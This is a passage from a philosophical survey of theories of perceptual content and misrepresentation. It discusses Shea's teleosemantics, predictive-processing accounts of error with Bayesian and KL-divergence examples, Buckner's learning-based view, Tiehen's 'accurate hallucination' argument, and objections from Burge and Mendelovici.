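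Many inner states are less directly connected with success than a place cell. In another of Shea's cases, some states correlate with the colours of surfaces and others with motion in small regions of the visual field. The system combines them into a state that correlates with the direction in which a whole object is moving. The animal's reaching movements succeeded because the object was moving in that direction. Colour doesn't explain this success, but it helps explain how the final state came to correlate with the direction. Shea finds the contents of the earlier states by looking for a set of conditions that together make that direction more likely, in a way that matches how the earlier states together cause the final one.

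Colours and local motions meet this requirement, but other conditions may meet it too. The light that moving, coloured surfaces reflect onto the retina also makes a certain direction more likely, and the inner states match it at least as closely as they match the surfaces. Shea requires the conditions to be the causal basis of the final state's correlation with the direction, but the light is part of that basis. The distality problem may therefore return for these earlier states.

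### Which conditions explain success?

Egan thinks Shea's way of choosing among correlations depends on theorists' preferences. Her example is a frog whose visual state correlates with flies, with small dark moving things and with nutritious flying objects. She argues that all three correlations are objective and that the frog exploits them equally. Shea favours the correlation with nutritious objects, which gives a simpler explanation of how the frog gets nutrients, but Egan thinks a preference for simple explanations is a fact about the theorists who give them.

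Shea answers that the difference is in what causes success. He says a longer text is usually harder to explain, but its length depends on its number of words, not on how hard it is to explain. Similarly, an explanation that mentions only causes may be easier to follow, but this ease isn't what makes them causes.

This seems right about the black dot. The rat would still have reached the food by the same route if someone had wiped the dot off the floor at L. If someone had painted a dot elsewhere and put the rat beside it, the same movements would not have taken the rat to the food. The test resembles Neander's, except that it concerns the causes of success rather than those of the inner state. It works less well when two descriptions are hard to separate. Shea admits that it may be unclear whether the biological category "fly" or the ecological category "flying nutritious object" causes the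 frog's success.

The theory also faces Neander's objection to Millikan, that it makes contents too specific. The rat reached the food because it was at L and because no cat was on the way. Shea's weak notion of correlation doesn't keep the absence of a cat out of the content. Suppose the rat is at L 10 per cent of the time, the place cell fires only then, and the way to the food is clear 90 per cent of the time, wherever the rat is.

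| Condition | Probability overall | Probability when the cell fires |
|---|---|---|
| The rat is at L | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| The way is clear | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The rat is at L and the way is clear | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The cell's firing makes the combined condition ten times more probable, as it does the simple one, and the combined condition explains the rat's success more fully. Shea could require the firing to correlate with each part of the content separately, which would exclude the way being clear. But if cats happened to avoid L and the route from it, the firing would also correlate with the way being clear, and "no cat" would again be part of the content.

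A better reply is that the cell has several uses. The rat also sets off from L towards water and its nest, and a cat on the way to the food doesn't affect those journeys. Shea similarly says that the frog's visual state would be more likely to mean "little black thing" if the frog used it for several purposes. But a cat at L itself would ruin every journey that starts there, so "at L, with no cat here" also fits all the cell's uses. The theory therefore seems to inherit the problem in a milder form.

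### What content adds to a causal explanation

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe two people looking at the same scene, one of them through prism glasses that flip the image. At least at first, the person with the glasses reaches left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that this person's visual system misrepresents where the object is. Information alone gives no basis for saying so, because both people's visual states carry the same amount of information about where things are.

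On Shea's theory, the visual state is wrong when the glasses first go on, because its content depends on earlier occasions when it led to successful reaching. People who keep the glasses on usually learn to reach correctly again, and the new successes may eventually give the state a new content. It is unclear when this happens, just as it is unclear when Dretske's learning period ends. Rosa Cao describes a related view on which functions depend on present rather than past selection pressure. On this view, the content could arguably change as soon as the glasses go on, since learning immediately starts to favour reaching the other way. It would then be harder to say that the visual state was ever wrong.

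Shea also allows for degrees of error. Suppose that when a certain state occurred during learning, objects were moving at an average of 100 degrees per second, with a standard deviation of 10, and actions suited to these speeds brought rewards. The state then represents the whole distribution. If the average later falls to 95 and the standard deviation rises to 15, the state is somewhat inaccurate, and the size of the mismatch should help explain how often, or by how much, the actions go wrong.

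For Shea, the purpose of content is to explain success by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation. One could instead list every pattern of light that reaches the rat's eyes at L and every series of muscle movements that follows. That list might be accurate on each occasion but leave out what the occasions have in common, which is that the rat starts at L and ends up at the food.

Egan agrees that an explanation should include L and the food, but thinks it can leave out content. It needs only the facts that the cell's firing correlates with being at L and leads to certain movements. She regards calling the firing a representation of L as a convenient gloss on these facts. Shea replies that correlations don't explain why reaching the food counts as a success and running into a wall does not. We also need the history of stabilisation to explain that.

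Egan could add that history to her explanation and still not use the word "represents". Shea responds that anyone who accepts all these facts has accepted content, whether or not they use the word. He also thinks the facts belong together, because selection and learning favour robust outcomes, and computing with states that correlate with the world is a good way to produce them. The same combination therefore turns up in many different systems. On this view, the place cell's error at M is objective, since the cell fires without the condition that explained the rat's earlier success.

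Rupert objects that cognitive science tries to explain behaviour that departs from what chance would predict, not success and failure. After reading a page of text, for example, people write answers that correlate with what was on the page. A parent may call good answers a success, but a psychologist can model the process without doing so. In other experiments, people who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" in a list of furniture. It is hard to say what would make this a success or a failure.

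Shea replies that he is asking which behaviour counts as successful, not what cognitive science as a whole explains. In some of Rupert's examples, such as delusions, misrepresentation explains why things go badly for someone. Others, including the effect of "stamp", depend on properties of the vehicle, not its content. "Success" also does not imply approval, since an accurate perception can help someone stab a person in the heart.

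Rupert also argues from behaviour with no obvious function, such as doodling on a notebook. Shea might say that the states behind such behaviour get their content from other, successful behaviour. But Shea classifies states partly by how the system processes them, and Rupert doubts that the processing is similar enough in the two cases. Hallucinations may raise the same difficulty if they involve perceptual states that the brain processes in an unusual way. Rupert proposes instead to treat past correlations, learning and selection as variables and measure how much each contributes to behaviour. Such a model might predict when someone will greet Pat, but it doesn't by itself imply that greeting a stranger as Pat is a mistake.

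Krakauer mainly objects that Shea finds representations in systems too simple to have them. He thinks that genuine representation requires a model that an animal can use independently of its present input. Shea answers with an analogy from physics. We need general relativity to explain Mercury's orbit but not the path of a cannonball, yet the structures that the theory describes are present in both cases. In the same way, a simple system may have representations even if we can explain its behaviour without mentioning them. If so, whether a state is a representation must depend on the combination of facts that Shea describes, not on whether it is useful to talk about content.

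Shea is unsure whether the theory could extend to conscious thought, where people also give reasons and correct one another. His later book, *Concepts at the Interface*, is about thinking that uses concepts. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, he agrees with the philosopher Eric Margolis that a fuller account of such thinking would need to include more about the role of natural language.

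## Hierarchical models of perception and their limits in explaining error

According to the theories discussed so far, whether a perception is correct depends on facts that the perceiver usually can't consult, such as what natural selection favoured or which earlier actions succeeded. But perceivers sometimes discover their own mistakes. Someone who takes the animal in the field for a sheep expects it to bleat, and if it barks, they can tell that something is wrong. This kind of mismatch between expectation and input is central to perception according to *predictive processing*, a family of theories in neuroscience and philosophy.

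### How a layered model infers causes

The same pattern of light can come from many different things, so the brain has to infer what produced it. According to predictive processing, it does so with a *generative model*, an internal model that predicts sensory input from hypotheses about its hidden causes. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, describe such a model as a stack of layers. The lower layers deal with fine detail that changes quickly, and the higher ones with things that change more slowly. In the field, a high layer might contain the hypothesis that a sheep is present, a lower one might deal with shape and colour, and the lowest with the activity of the eye's receptors. The layers interact as follows:

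1. Each layer sends the layer below it a prediction of that layer's activity.
2. The lower layer compares the prediction with its actual activity.
3. It sends back only the difference, the *prediction error*.
4. The higher layer adjusts its hypothesis to reduce the error, and passes any error it can't remove to the layer above.
5. The cycle repeats until the whole stack has as little error as it can reach.

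Sending only the errors saves effort. In *Perception as Controlled Hallucination*, Tiehen illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Andy Clark. Neighbouring pixels in a picture usually have similar colours, so a computer can store the picture compactly by recording only the exceptions.

A perceiver can also reduce prediction error by acting. In Pain and Mann's example, someone wakes at night and sees a sinister figure in the corner. The hypothesis that a person is there explains the dim shape well, but it also predicts that a person would be visible with the light on. The frightened perceiver switches on the light and sees a pile of clothes on a chair. The hypothesis now produces a large error, and a new one replaces it.

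### The best inference can be wrong

Suppose that nine in ten animals in the field at night are sheep and the rest are dogs. Before looking, the observer's model gives "sheep" a *prior* probability of 0.9. The observer then sees the kind of blurred shape that a sheep produces 30 per cent of the time and a dog 60 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, multiplies each prior by the probability of the shape given that animal, then divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.33.

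| | Sheep | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of the shape, given the animal | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Probability of the animal, given the shape | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Surprise of the animal | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Surprise of the shape, given the animal | 1.74 bits | 0.74 bits |
| Total surprise | 1.89 bits | 4.06 bits |

The last three rows restate the calculation in terms closer to prediction error. The *surprise* of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability, so improbable events have high surprise. The shape is more surprising if the animal is a sheep than if it is a dog, but a dog in this field is surprising enough that "sheep" has the lower total. A system that chooses the hypothesis with the least total surprise therefore chooses the most probable one according to Bayes' rule.

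An observer sees a shape and judges that the animal is a sheep, but it is a dog. The observer has still made the best possible use of the evidence, because about 82 of every 100 such shapes come from sheep. Anyone who called them all dogs would be wrong far more often. But a careless observer who ignored the prior would have said "dog" this time and been right. So misperception can't be the same thing as bad inference.

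Information in higher layers can prevent some of these errors. If the observer knows that the farmer's dogs are out tonight, the prior for "sheep" might fall to 0.5. On seeing the same shape, the observer would then assign "sheep" a probability of only 0.33. But a model that takes more information into account can still be wrong, because improbable things sometimes happen.

Some real illusions seem to arise in this way. In 2002 Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson published a Bayesian model of how people see motion. It assumes that the visual system's measurements of motion are noisy and that slow motions are more common than fast ones. The noisier the measurement, the more the expectation of slow motion affects the result. In a simple case, the rule is:

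new estimate = prediction + weight × (input − prediction)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error. The weight is the *precision* (inverse variance) of the input divided by the combined precision of the input and the prediction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predicted speed is 0 with a standard deviation of 10 degrees per second, and that the eye measures 10. If the pattern has high contrast and the measurement has a standard deviation of 5, the measurement's weight is 0.04 ÷ 0.05 = 0.8, so the estimate is 8. If the pattern is faint and the measurement's standard deviation is 10, the weight is 0.5 and the estimate is 5. Faint patterns should therefore look slower than clear ones, and they often do.

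The model also explains why a thin, slanted rhombus moving horizontally appears to move horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast. Each edge on its own shows only the motion at right angles to it, and the edges of a thin rhombus all slant in much the same direction. At low contrast, the measurements are poor, so a slow diagonal motion fits them almost as well as the faster horizontal one, and the expectation of slow motion favours the diagonal. The visual system therefore makes a reasonable estimate that is wrong about the rhombus's direction.

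This supports the view that perception resembles Bayesian inference, but it doesn't show that the brain carries out the inference by passing predictions and errors between layers. Tiehen mentions Michael Rescorla's objection that the evidence for that mechanism is weaker and more speculative.

### Errors that cause trouble later

Hohwy appeals to consequences to explain what is wrong with seeing the dog as a sheep. As Kiefer reports the view, a misperception is a perceptual inference that reduces prediction error in the short term but undermines its reduction in the long term. Seeing a sheep accounts for the blurred shape well enough for now, but it leaves the observer with false beliefs about where the sheep and dogs are, and those beliefs lead to false predictions. Kiefer adds that the inference slightly changes the observer's priors, which makes the same mistake more likely next time.

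Hohwy hoped to connect this idea with Eliasmith's and Usher's theories, on which content depends on mutual information. As a model's long-term error falls, its states should share more information with the world. Kiefer answers that the two ideas are independent, because future errors become more likely as a result of what the observer infers from "sheep", and the statistical dependence of that state on sheep doesn't help explain why.

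Some misperceptions also lead to no later errors. The observer might glance at the dog, walk on and never think about it again. Eliasmith had raised the case of a perceiver who dies immediately afterwards. Kiefer suggests that a misperception need only raise the risk of future errors, given the way the world actually is. Hohwy finds this tempting, since it is uncomfortable to have to know someone's whole life before we can say whether they misperceived something. But he grants that it takes much more work to separate short-term from long-term error, and actual from merely possible error.

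Whether a misperception increases long-term error also depends on what we compare it with. A general policy of taking such shapes for sheep keeps long-term error as low as the evidence allows. The observer does worse only by comparison with seeing this particular animal as a dog. Accurate perceptions can also increase later error, since someone who correctly identifies a rare visitor to the field may then expect it too often. Kiefer's repair implies that a misperception leaves the observer with a worse model of the world. That seems right, but a worse model is one that fits the world less well, and we can't judge the fit without knowing what the model represents. Later error therefore looks more like a symptom of misrepresentation than what makes something a misrepresentation.

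Kiefer also thinks the distality problem is especially serious for layered models, because each layer depends more closely on its neighbours than on anything in the field, and the model works by predicting its own states. If every prediction represents what it predicts, the brain represents the field only through many layers of representations of itself.

Hohwy replies that we should consider the whole hierarchy. Receptor activity changes from moment to moment while the animal stays the same. A state in a high layer also changes slowly, so it may match the animal better than it matches any receptor. The model predicts the rapid changes by placing a cause at a certain depth, and placing it nearer or farther away would lead to more error in the long run.

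This helps with momentary patterns on the retina, but less with the whole series of patterns over the last few minutes, because information about the animal reaches the brain only through that series. Hohwy accepts that his reply depends on how the model describes the hidden cause, not on causal connections alone.

He also claims that all perceptual inference is misperception to some degree, because some prediction error always remains. As Kiefer reconstructs the reasoning, a high layer changes its hypothesis only when an error signal reaches it, so if the earlier predictions had been perfect, there would have been no new perception. But Kiefer worries that this stretches the word "misperception", since perceiving something usually means learning something one didn't expect.

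In these models, correcting a mistake is difficult to distinguish from settling an open question. Suppose four competing hypotheses each have a probability of 0.25, and information from a higher layer raises one to 0.75. The others have to fall to about 0.08 each. One could describe this as correcting three estimates or as ending a period of indecision. Kiefer suggests that the brain usually settles such questions quickly, and that the stable perceptions people report may exist only afterwards.

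Even if Hohwy is right that misperception is a matter of degree, the amount of remaining prediction error can't fully explain it. Someone who sees a real sheep in flickering light may have more remaining prediction error than someone who mistakes a motionless dog for a sheep.

### Measuring misrepresentation

Kiefer and Hohwy later worked together on a more exact proposal. When there are many possible causes, exact Bayesian inference takes too much computation, so the brain would have to approximate it. Let *h* stand for the hypotheses and *e* for the sensory input. The exact result of inference with the brain's generative model is p(h|e), and the brain's approximation is q(h). The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far the approximation is from the exact result:

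KL(q(h) ‖ p(h|e)) = Σ q(h) log [q(h) / p(h|e)]

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and otherwise positive. The brain can reduce it without first working out p(h|e), because of an identity:

KL(q(h) ‖ p(h|e)) + L = log p(e), where L = Σ q(h) log [p(h,e) / q(h)]

The right-hand side is fixed once the input has arrived, so any change to q(h) that raises L lowers the divergence by the same amount. L depends only on q(h) and the model's priors and likelihoods. On this proposal, the divergence is the degree of misrepresentation.

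A generative model does not specify how an observer approximates the posterior. In the field example, the exact posterior is 0.82 for "sheep" and 0.18 for "dog", but three observers with the same generative model might approximate it differently.

| Probability given to "sheep" | Divergence from the exact posterior | Best guess | Is the guess true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0 bits | Sheep | No |
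| 0.95 | 0.11 bits | Sheep | No |
| 0.18 | 1.38 bits | Dog | Yes |

The perfect reasoner scores zero on Kiefer and Hohwy's measure despite being wrong, and the observer who is right has the worst approximation. They recognise that this measure detects only misrepresentation relative to the brain's own model, so they add a second, KL(p(h|e) ‖ c(h)), which compares the model with c(h), the probabilities that the causes in the environment determine. The perceiver can't calculate the second measure, but an outside observer could in principle. Kiefer and Hohwy expect the two measures to correlate over time because sensory input from the world keeps correcting the model.

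The second measure doesn't detect the mistake about the dog either. If nine in ten of the animals really are sheep, and the animals produce such shapes at the rates in the example, the true probability of a sheep given the shape is also 0.82, so the divergence is again zero. Kiefer and Hohwy accept that a good model will sometimes select a false hypothesis, and they treat their measures as averages.

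We could let c(h) assign probability 1 to the dog actually there. The divergence would then be infinite for anyone who gave "sheep" any chance. Reversing the order of the two distributions avoids this and gives 2.46 bits for the perfect reasoner. That is a sensible score for a single mistake, but it is just the surprise of the correct answer, and we can calculate it only if we already know what would make the observer's state true.

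The proposal also makes error harder to distinguish from ignorance. A perceiver might have a single hypothesis, "dog-or-sheep", for both animals. If the dogs are about 50 centimetres tall and the sheep about 80, the model might fit one bell curve to both, centred on 65, a height that few of the animals have. Because the model predicts badly, Kiefer and Hohwy conclude that it misrepresents the world, and that ignorance and misrepresentation are not deeply different. This is plausible for a model that treats two kinds of animal as one. But an observer who has both hypotheses and can't yet choose between them has made no mistake, and Kiefer and Hohwy do distinguish the two cases.

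### What makes a model fit the world?

Applying the second measure requires a theory of content, because we have to decide what the observer's 0.82 is a probability *of*. The observer is badly wrong if it is the probability of a sheep, but nearly right if it is the probability of a sheep or a dog at night.

Kiefer and Hohwy explain content by a structural correspondence between the model and the causes of its input. The state for "sheep" predicts wool and bleating, and the one for "dog" predicts barking. Each state gets its content from its place in the whole network. Error is possible because a dog can activate the state whose place in the network corresponds to sheep.

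Paweł Gładziejewski gave the main argument that generative models represent in this way, comparing them to maps. Pain and Mann summarise three respects in which he thinks a model matches the world. Its states are related to sensory activity as things in the world are related to their sensory effects. They influence one another as those things do. And the model's priors match how common the things are. Facchin, in *Are generative models structural representations?*, lists the conditions that Gładziejewski places on a structural representation:

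- its structure is similar to that of its target;
- it guides the system's actions towards the target;
- it can do so when it is not in causal contact with the target;
- the system can detect when it is in error.

The last condition makes error detection part of what it is to be a representation. A traveller can't usually compare a map with the land directly, but can discover an error by failing to arrive. The failure doesn't show whether the map is wrong or the traveller has misjudged their position on it. Mistaking the dog in the field for a sheep is an error of the second sort. The observer's model of dogs and sheep may be excellent, but the observer has picked the wrong part of it. An unexpected bark is ambiguous in the same way as the failure to arrive, because the animal might not be a sheep, or there might just be a dog nearby as well.

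Facchin argues that neither Gładziejewski's argument nor the alternatives offered so far establish that generative models are structural representations. On Gładziejewski's definition, the vehicle itself has to be structurally similar to the target and, as in Shea's theory, the brain's later processing has to depend on that similarity. Even if a scientist's diagram with an arrow from "sheep" to "bleating" matches the farm, someone still has to show that neurons stand in matching relations and that the brain uses them. Gładziejewski left largely open how the brain encodes probabilities. Facchin's criticism therefore shows that the structural view still needs adequate support, not that it is false.

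Correspondence also can't explain by itself which place a model is about. A model that fits a field in Wales might fit one in New Zealand equally well. If there is a sheep at the corresponding spot in New Zealand, the observer in Wales has a state that is true of the wrong field. The obvious answer is that light from the Welsh field is reaching the observer's eyes, but this brings causes back into the theory. Kiefer and Hohwy regard correlations with outside causes as a predictable effect of having a good model, not as what gives it content. For perception, at least, that seems to leave out the role of causes in determining which place the model is about.

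### Giving the signals functions

Pain and Mann keep structural correspondence for the models in each layer and add Millikan's theory for the signals between layers. Neighbouring layers act as producer and consumer, with the higher layer producing predictions that the lower one uses and the lower layer producing error signals that the higher one uses. Both layers have the function of reducing prediction error in the long term. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, learning favours an accurate model of the lever because that model helps the rat get the food.

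A prediction can both describe the world and direct an action. When the rat is about to press the lever, its brain predicts the sensations of a pressed lever, and the rat removes the resulting error by pressing. Pain and Mann mostly describe the prediction as false at first, because the lever isn't yet down. On that view, ordinary actions begin with a misrepresentation. It seems more natural to say that the prediction is about the near future and the rat makes it true, an alternative they leave open.

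On one view, error signals represent how far a prediction was from the input. The argument for this view adapts one that Shea made about reward signals. Suppose an animal expects 4 drops of juice and gets 3. The error is −1, and if the animal learns at a rate of 0.5, its expectation falls to 3.5. This improves later predictions because the signal matched the actual shortfall. If noise in the brain had changed the signal to −2, the signal itself would have been wrong.

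A layer further from the senses can inform one that is closer to them because it can combine information from several lower layers and keep it for longer. Pain and Mann compare the higher layer to an analyst who never leaves home but receives letters from many forgetful servants. By combining the letters, the analyst can eventually know more than any one servant.

Pain and Mann defend using two theories of content on the grounds that different experiments require different notions of representation. In a study by Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen, rhesus monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and got a drink if they were right. They could instead choose a sure target for about 80 per cent of the drink, and did so more often when the task was harder. Pain and Mann think that a theory based on function is well suited to explaining how brain signals come to represent the value of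 a reward. But the experiment doesn't test whether the monkeys have generative models, and Pain and Mann don't think it is settled that brains contain them.

In the example of the dog in the field, the content of a prediction depends largely on which function we assign to the layers. If their only function is to reduce prediction error, a prediction succeeds when it matches the coming input, so it seems to be about that input. Pain and Mann sometimes relate predictions to the input of the layer below and sometimes to the lever. They argue that reducing error in the long term amounts to representing the world accurately, but they acknowledge that reducing error can make a model less accurate, as in some illusions.

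To show that a perceptual state means "sheep" and not "sheep-like input", predictive processing theorists can appeal to its further function of guiding the shepherd to sheep. Millikan's theory then explains why the state has that content, and predictive processing explains how the brain performs the function. But the hypothesis "sheep" belongs to a model, and models get their content from structural correspondence. Facchin's doubts therefore still apply to the state we most want to explain.

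### Content from future corrections

Buckner uses error correction to determine content directly. To avoid the dilemma he posed for Dretske, between too little room for error and too many contents, he considers how learning is changing a state as well as how it has changed it in the past. On his view, a state's content is whatever property error-correcting learning makes the state systematically likely to track better in the animal's environment, if learning changes the state at all.

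He explains the idea with a model of the hippocampus by Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers. Their network predicts its next input from its present one, and adjusts its connections when the prediction is wrong. It learns to treat patterns that lead to different outcomes differently. Its narrow middle layer has too few units to store everything, so it merges patterns that lead to the same outcome. Over time, its states tend to settle on groups of features that reliably occur together, such as those of a natural kind.

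Suppose an animal's "duck" state occurs in response to a plastic decoy. The animal has learned to expect quacking and feathers from ducks. There is no quacking, so the animal may give more weight to quacking in future. This answers the objection that Buckner's theory is circular, or that it lets the future affect the present. The animal detects the error by comparing its present expectations with its present input, and needs no information about what the state will eventually track. Revisions can also be incorrect, but a bad revision leads to more errors, so it is less likely to last.

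Buckner's three-year-old daughter called a tiger at the zoo a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past abilities suggest that her mental state meant something like "cat or tiger". Buckner says it already meant "cat", because she was very likely to learn the difference, and so she was mistaken about the tiger. Unlike Dretske's early theory, his account allows for error before learning has ended.

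Buckner also applies the theory to a long dispute about whether animals can represent that another animal *sees* something, or only the direction of its gaze. Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner trained ravens to look through a peephole and steal food that an experimenter had hidden. The ravens later hid their own food beside a covered window with an open peephole, while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. Although they had no gaze to follow, they hid the food much as they did when another raven was visible through the open window, and not as they did when they could hear a raven but the window was covered and there was no open peephole. Buckner concludes that the ravens' mental state had meant "seeing" even before they learned about peepholes.

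The experiment hasn't convinced some sceptics. Even if it shows that ravens represent seeing, it doesn't favour Buckner's theory over one based on past success, since hiding food had presumably also worked better when no other raven saw it.

Buckner's theory gives an attractive result when an observer sees a dog in a field at night and responds as if it were a sheep. If the observer is likely to walk over, hear a bark and become better at telling sheep from dogs, the observer's state means "sheep" and is false of the dog. But if the dogs in another field always slip away silently and nobody ever discovers the mistake, learning would probably not make the state track sheep any better, and its content might include dogs at night. Two observers with identical brains could then differ in whether they had made a mistake. Buckner accepts part of this, since he doesn't think we should give a state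 a content that the animal could never learn to track, even with good evidence of its errors. Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski require only that an animal can detect an error, while Buckner also requires a disposition to make the error less likely.

The direction of learning can also be uncertain. A child's "cat" state might develop into one for tigers, or split in two. Buckner welcomes such cases as questions for research, and says that the content depends on which revision is in fact by far the most likely. He also requires the learning to function properly, so that an injury or a drug can't change the content by sending learning in a strange direction. But the theory then needs an account of proper functioning, and if that depends on what natural selection favoured the learning mechanism for doing, the theory still depends partly on the past.

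### Accurate hallucination

Proponents of predictive processing often say that perception is "controlled hallucination". Tiehen argues that, if their theory is right, this is literally true of many apparently successful perceptions. The argument starts from the causal theory of perception, on which someone sees that a thing has a certain feature only if three conditions hold:

- the person has an experience as of the thing having the feature;
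- the thing has the feature;
- the thing's having the feature causes the experience.

The philosopher H. P. Grice imagined someone whose experience of a clock on a shelf comes from a device that stimulates the brain. There is in fact a clock on the shelf, so the experience is accurate, but the person doesn't see the clock. Philosophers call this a *veridical hallucination*.

Now suppose the observer correctly expects a sheep in broad daylight. Light from the sheep produces activity in a low layer of the visual system. The prediction from the layer above matches this activity, so the low layer sends nothing back. Whether the sheep causes the higher layer's state depends on what we mean by "cause". If a cause is something that makes a difference, the sheep qualifies, because without it there would have been an error signal and the higher state would have changed. If a cause has to produce its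 effect through a physical process, such as a transfer of energy, the sheep doesn't qualify, because no such process runs from it to the higher layer.

The two views also disagree about a gardener who lets a plant die by not watering it. The failure to water the plant made a difference, but no physical process connects the gardener to the dead plant.

Tiehen thinks perception requires a physical process, because a perceiver has to receive something from the world. He compares the higher layer to a prisoner who writes down what he expects his mother's next letter to say. The guards pass on only the parts he got wrong. If he gets everything right, he hears nothing and has no contact with her. Tiehen also compares the higher layer's situation with an ordinary hallucination, in which a faulty lower layer sends nothing. If someone repaired the fault and the prediction happened to be right, the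 higher layer would still receive nothing. The hallucination would then be "controlled" only in the sense that an error signal would have corrected it if the prediction had been wrong.

One objection is that we seem to see shadows, holes and absences, which don't send us energy. Jean-Paul Sartre described seeing that his friend Pierre was absent from a café. Tiehen replies that we infer absences rather than see them. If we saw them, Sartre would also have seen the absence of everyone else who wasn't there.

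A more serious objection is that the higher state may have come from an earlier error signal. A sheep that walks into view unexpectedly produces an error, which leads to the hypothesis "sheep", so a physical chain connects the sheep to the later state. Tiehen answers that this objection accepts his view of causation, and that a critic who also grants that there is no more immediate connection agrees with him on what matters most. But whether the observer is hallucinating depends on whether the earlier chain is enough. If it isn't, the observer would see the sheep arrive and then start to hallucinate it as soon as the prediction became accurate.

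Tiehen's argument separates accuracy from successful perception without changing what the observer's state represents or whether it is accurate. On his view, an observer who fully expects a sheep and has one in front of them may be hallucinating it accurately, whereas an unexpected bark from the dog would reach the higher layers through a physical process and correct the mistake.

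## The case against reducing content to causes or functions

The theories discussed so far disagree about which facts give a perception its content, but they all assume that facts about causes, functions, learning or inner structure can do so. Several philosophers reject this assumption, for reasons that conflict with one another. Tyler Burge thinks that representation is real and needs no reduction to anything else. Frances Egan thinks that content is a useful way of describing a brain, and Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think that simple minds have no content.

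### Burge on where representation begins

Burge's 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity* starts from perceptual psychology. Vision scientists try to explain how the visual system gets from ambiguous patterns of light to a state that is usually right about the scene. Their explanations mention accuracy conditions because they are explaining accuracy and error. According to *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), Burge infers from this that representations have correctness conditions by their nature, so we can't reduce them to states that reliably respond to something or carry information about it, even if doing so is their biological function. On his view, perceptual psychology already explains things by appeal to representation, and philosophers don't need to define the term in other words.

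Burge holds that representation begins with perception. A review of *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his main concern as the distinction between perception and the mere registration of information by the senses. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains in a summary of the book, a perceiver can represent an object without language or knowledge of what makes it the object it is, as long as the object causes the perceiver's state in a suitable way and the state involves perceptual constancy. For example, the shepherd keeps seeing a sheep as the same size while it walks away. Dretske's bacterium has no comparable constancy, since it turns with whatever magnetic field is acting on it.

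Burge therefore objects that teleosemantics implies that far too many things have representations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan's theory arguably implies that all living things have them, and Shea's seems to imply that many plants and bacteria do. Burge thinks we should attribute representations only where they help to give a distinctively psychological explanation. The bacterium's magnets and the Earth's field explain why it swims into the sediment, and natural selection explains why it has magnets. It is hard to see what we would add by saying that the bacterium represents the sediment.

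Marc Artiga accepts that very simple organisms represent things, and argues that Burge begs the question when he denies that attributing representations to them explains anything. A defender of Artiga's view could say that content helps biologists explain why some bacteria reach safety and others, near a bar magnet, don't. If only psychological explanations count, Burge's standard excludes bacteria from the outset. But biologists could also explain the deaths without mentioning content, since the field no longer led downwards, so Artiga has to show that content adds something to this explanation.

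Other teleosemantic theorists accept that bacteria don't represent anything, and change the theory accordingly. Schulte proposed in 2015 that a system can produce sensory representations only if it has constancy mechanisms, and that all other representations presuppose sensory ones. This theory is no more liberal than Burge's. In it, constancy determines which states are representations, whereas in Schulte's later answer to the distality problem it determines what they are about. Patrick Butlin instead requires the consumer to be *active*, meaning that one process in it generates behaviour and a different process fits that behaviour to conditions in the environment. A reflex in which the stimulus simply sets off a movement would presumably fail this test.

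If the bacterium has no representations, we no longer need to decide whether its magnetosomes represent the sediment or the magnetic field, which is a real advantage of the restricted theories. These theories may also explain better than Burge does why constancy matters. A digital camera that corrects for the yellow light of a lamp keeps colours stable too, but nobody thinks it perceives anything. Schulte can reply that the camera's functions come from its designers, while Burge would have to explain why an animal's constancies are psychological when a camera's are not.

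Burge's argument is a good reason to think that perceptual representation is real, although Springle, in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, denies that it supports even the standard view that perceptual states have accuracy conditions. The argument is a weaker reason to think that representation is irreducible. Biologists explained inheritance using genes for decades before anyone knew what genes were made of, and finding out did not make genes any less real. Perceptual psychology also does not solve the distality problem by assuming an answer to it. A vision scientist who measures how often people misjudge an animal's size assumes that their visual states are about the animal, not its image on the retina.

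### A sense that is always wrong

In 2013 Angela Mendelovici raised a different problem, which applies to all theories on which a state represents what it tracks. These *tracking theories*, as she calls them, include the causal, informational and teleological accounts. She objects that they leave no room for *reliable misrepresentation*, in which a state is wrong in the same way every time it occurs, even in favourable conditions.

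Colour is the best-known possible case. A ripe tomato reflects long wavelengths of light more than short ones. Some philosophers and scientists hold that its surface does this but lacks the simple red quality that seems to cover it. If they are right, everyone who looks at a ripe tomato misperceives it, even in good light and with healthy eyes. But on Neander's theory, the visual state RED represents whatever property selection favoured the visual system for responding to. Tomatoes and other red things have that property, so RED is usually accurate. The theory therefore seems to refute this view of colour without any investigation of coloured things. Mendelovici thinks that whether a sense is reliably wrong should depend on what the world is like, so no theory of content should rule it out in advance.

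We would not expect evolution to remove consistent perceptual errors. A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kilograms too high still shows which of two people is heavier, and whether either has gained weight since last month. Similarly, an animal that sees all ripe fruit as having a quality that no fruit has can still pick out the ripe ones.

The scale also suggests how a tracking theorist should reply. It is wrong by 3 kilograms only because people have already given its numerals a meaning. If it showed unfamiliar symbols instead, and people learned to use them by weighing things, the symbol that appeared for a 70-kilogram person would come to mean 70 kilograms. No one has given perceptual states a meaning in advance, so Mendelovici needs something other than tracking to make RED stand for a quality that tomatoes lack.

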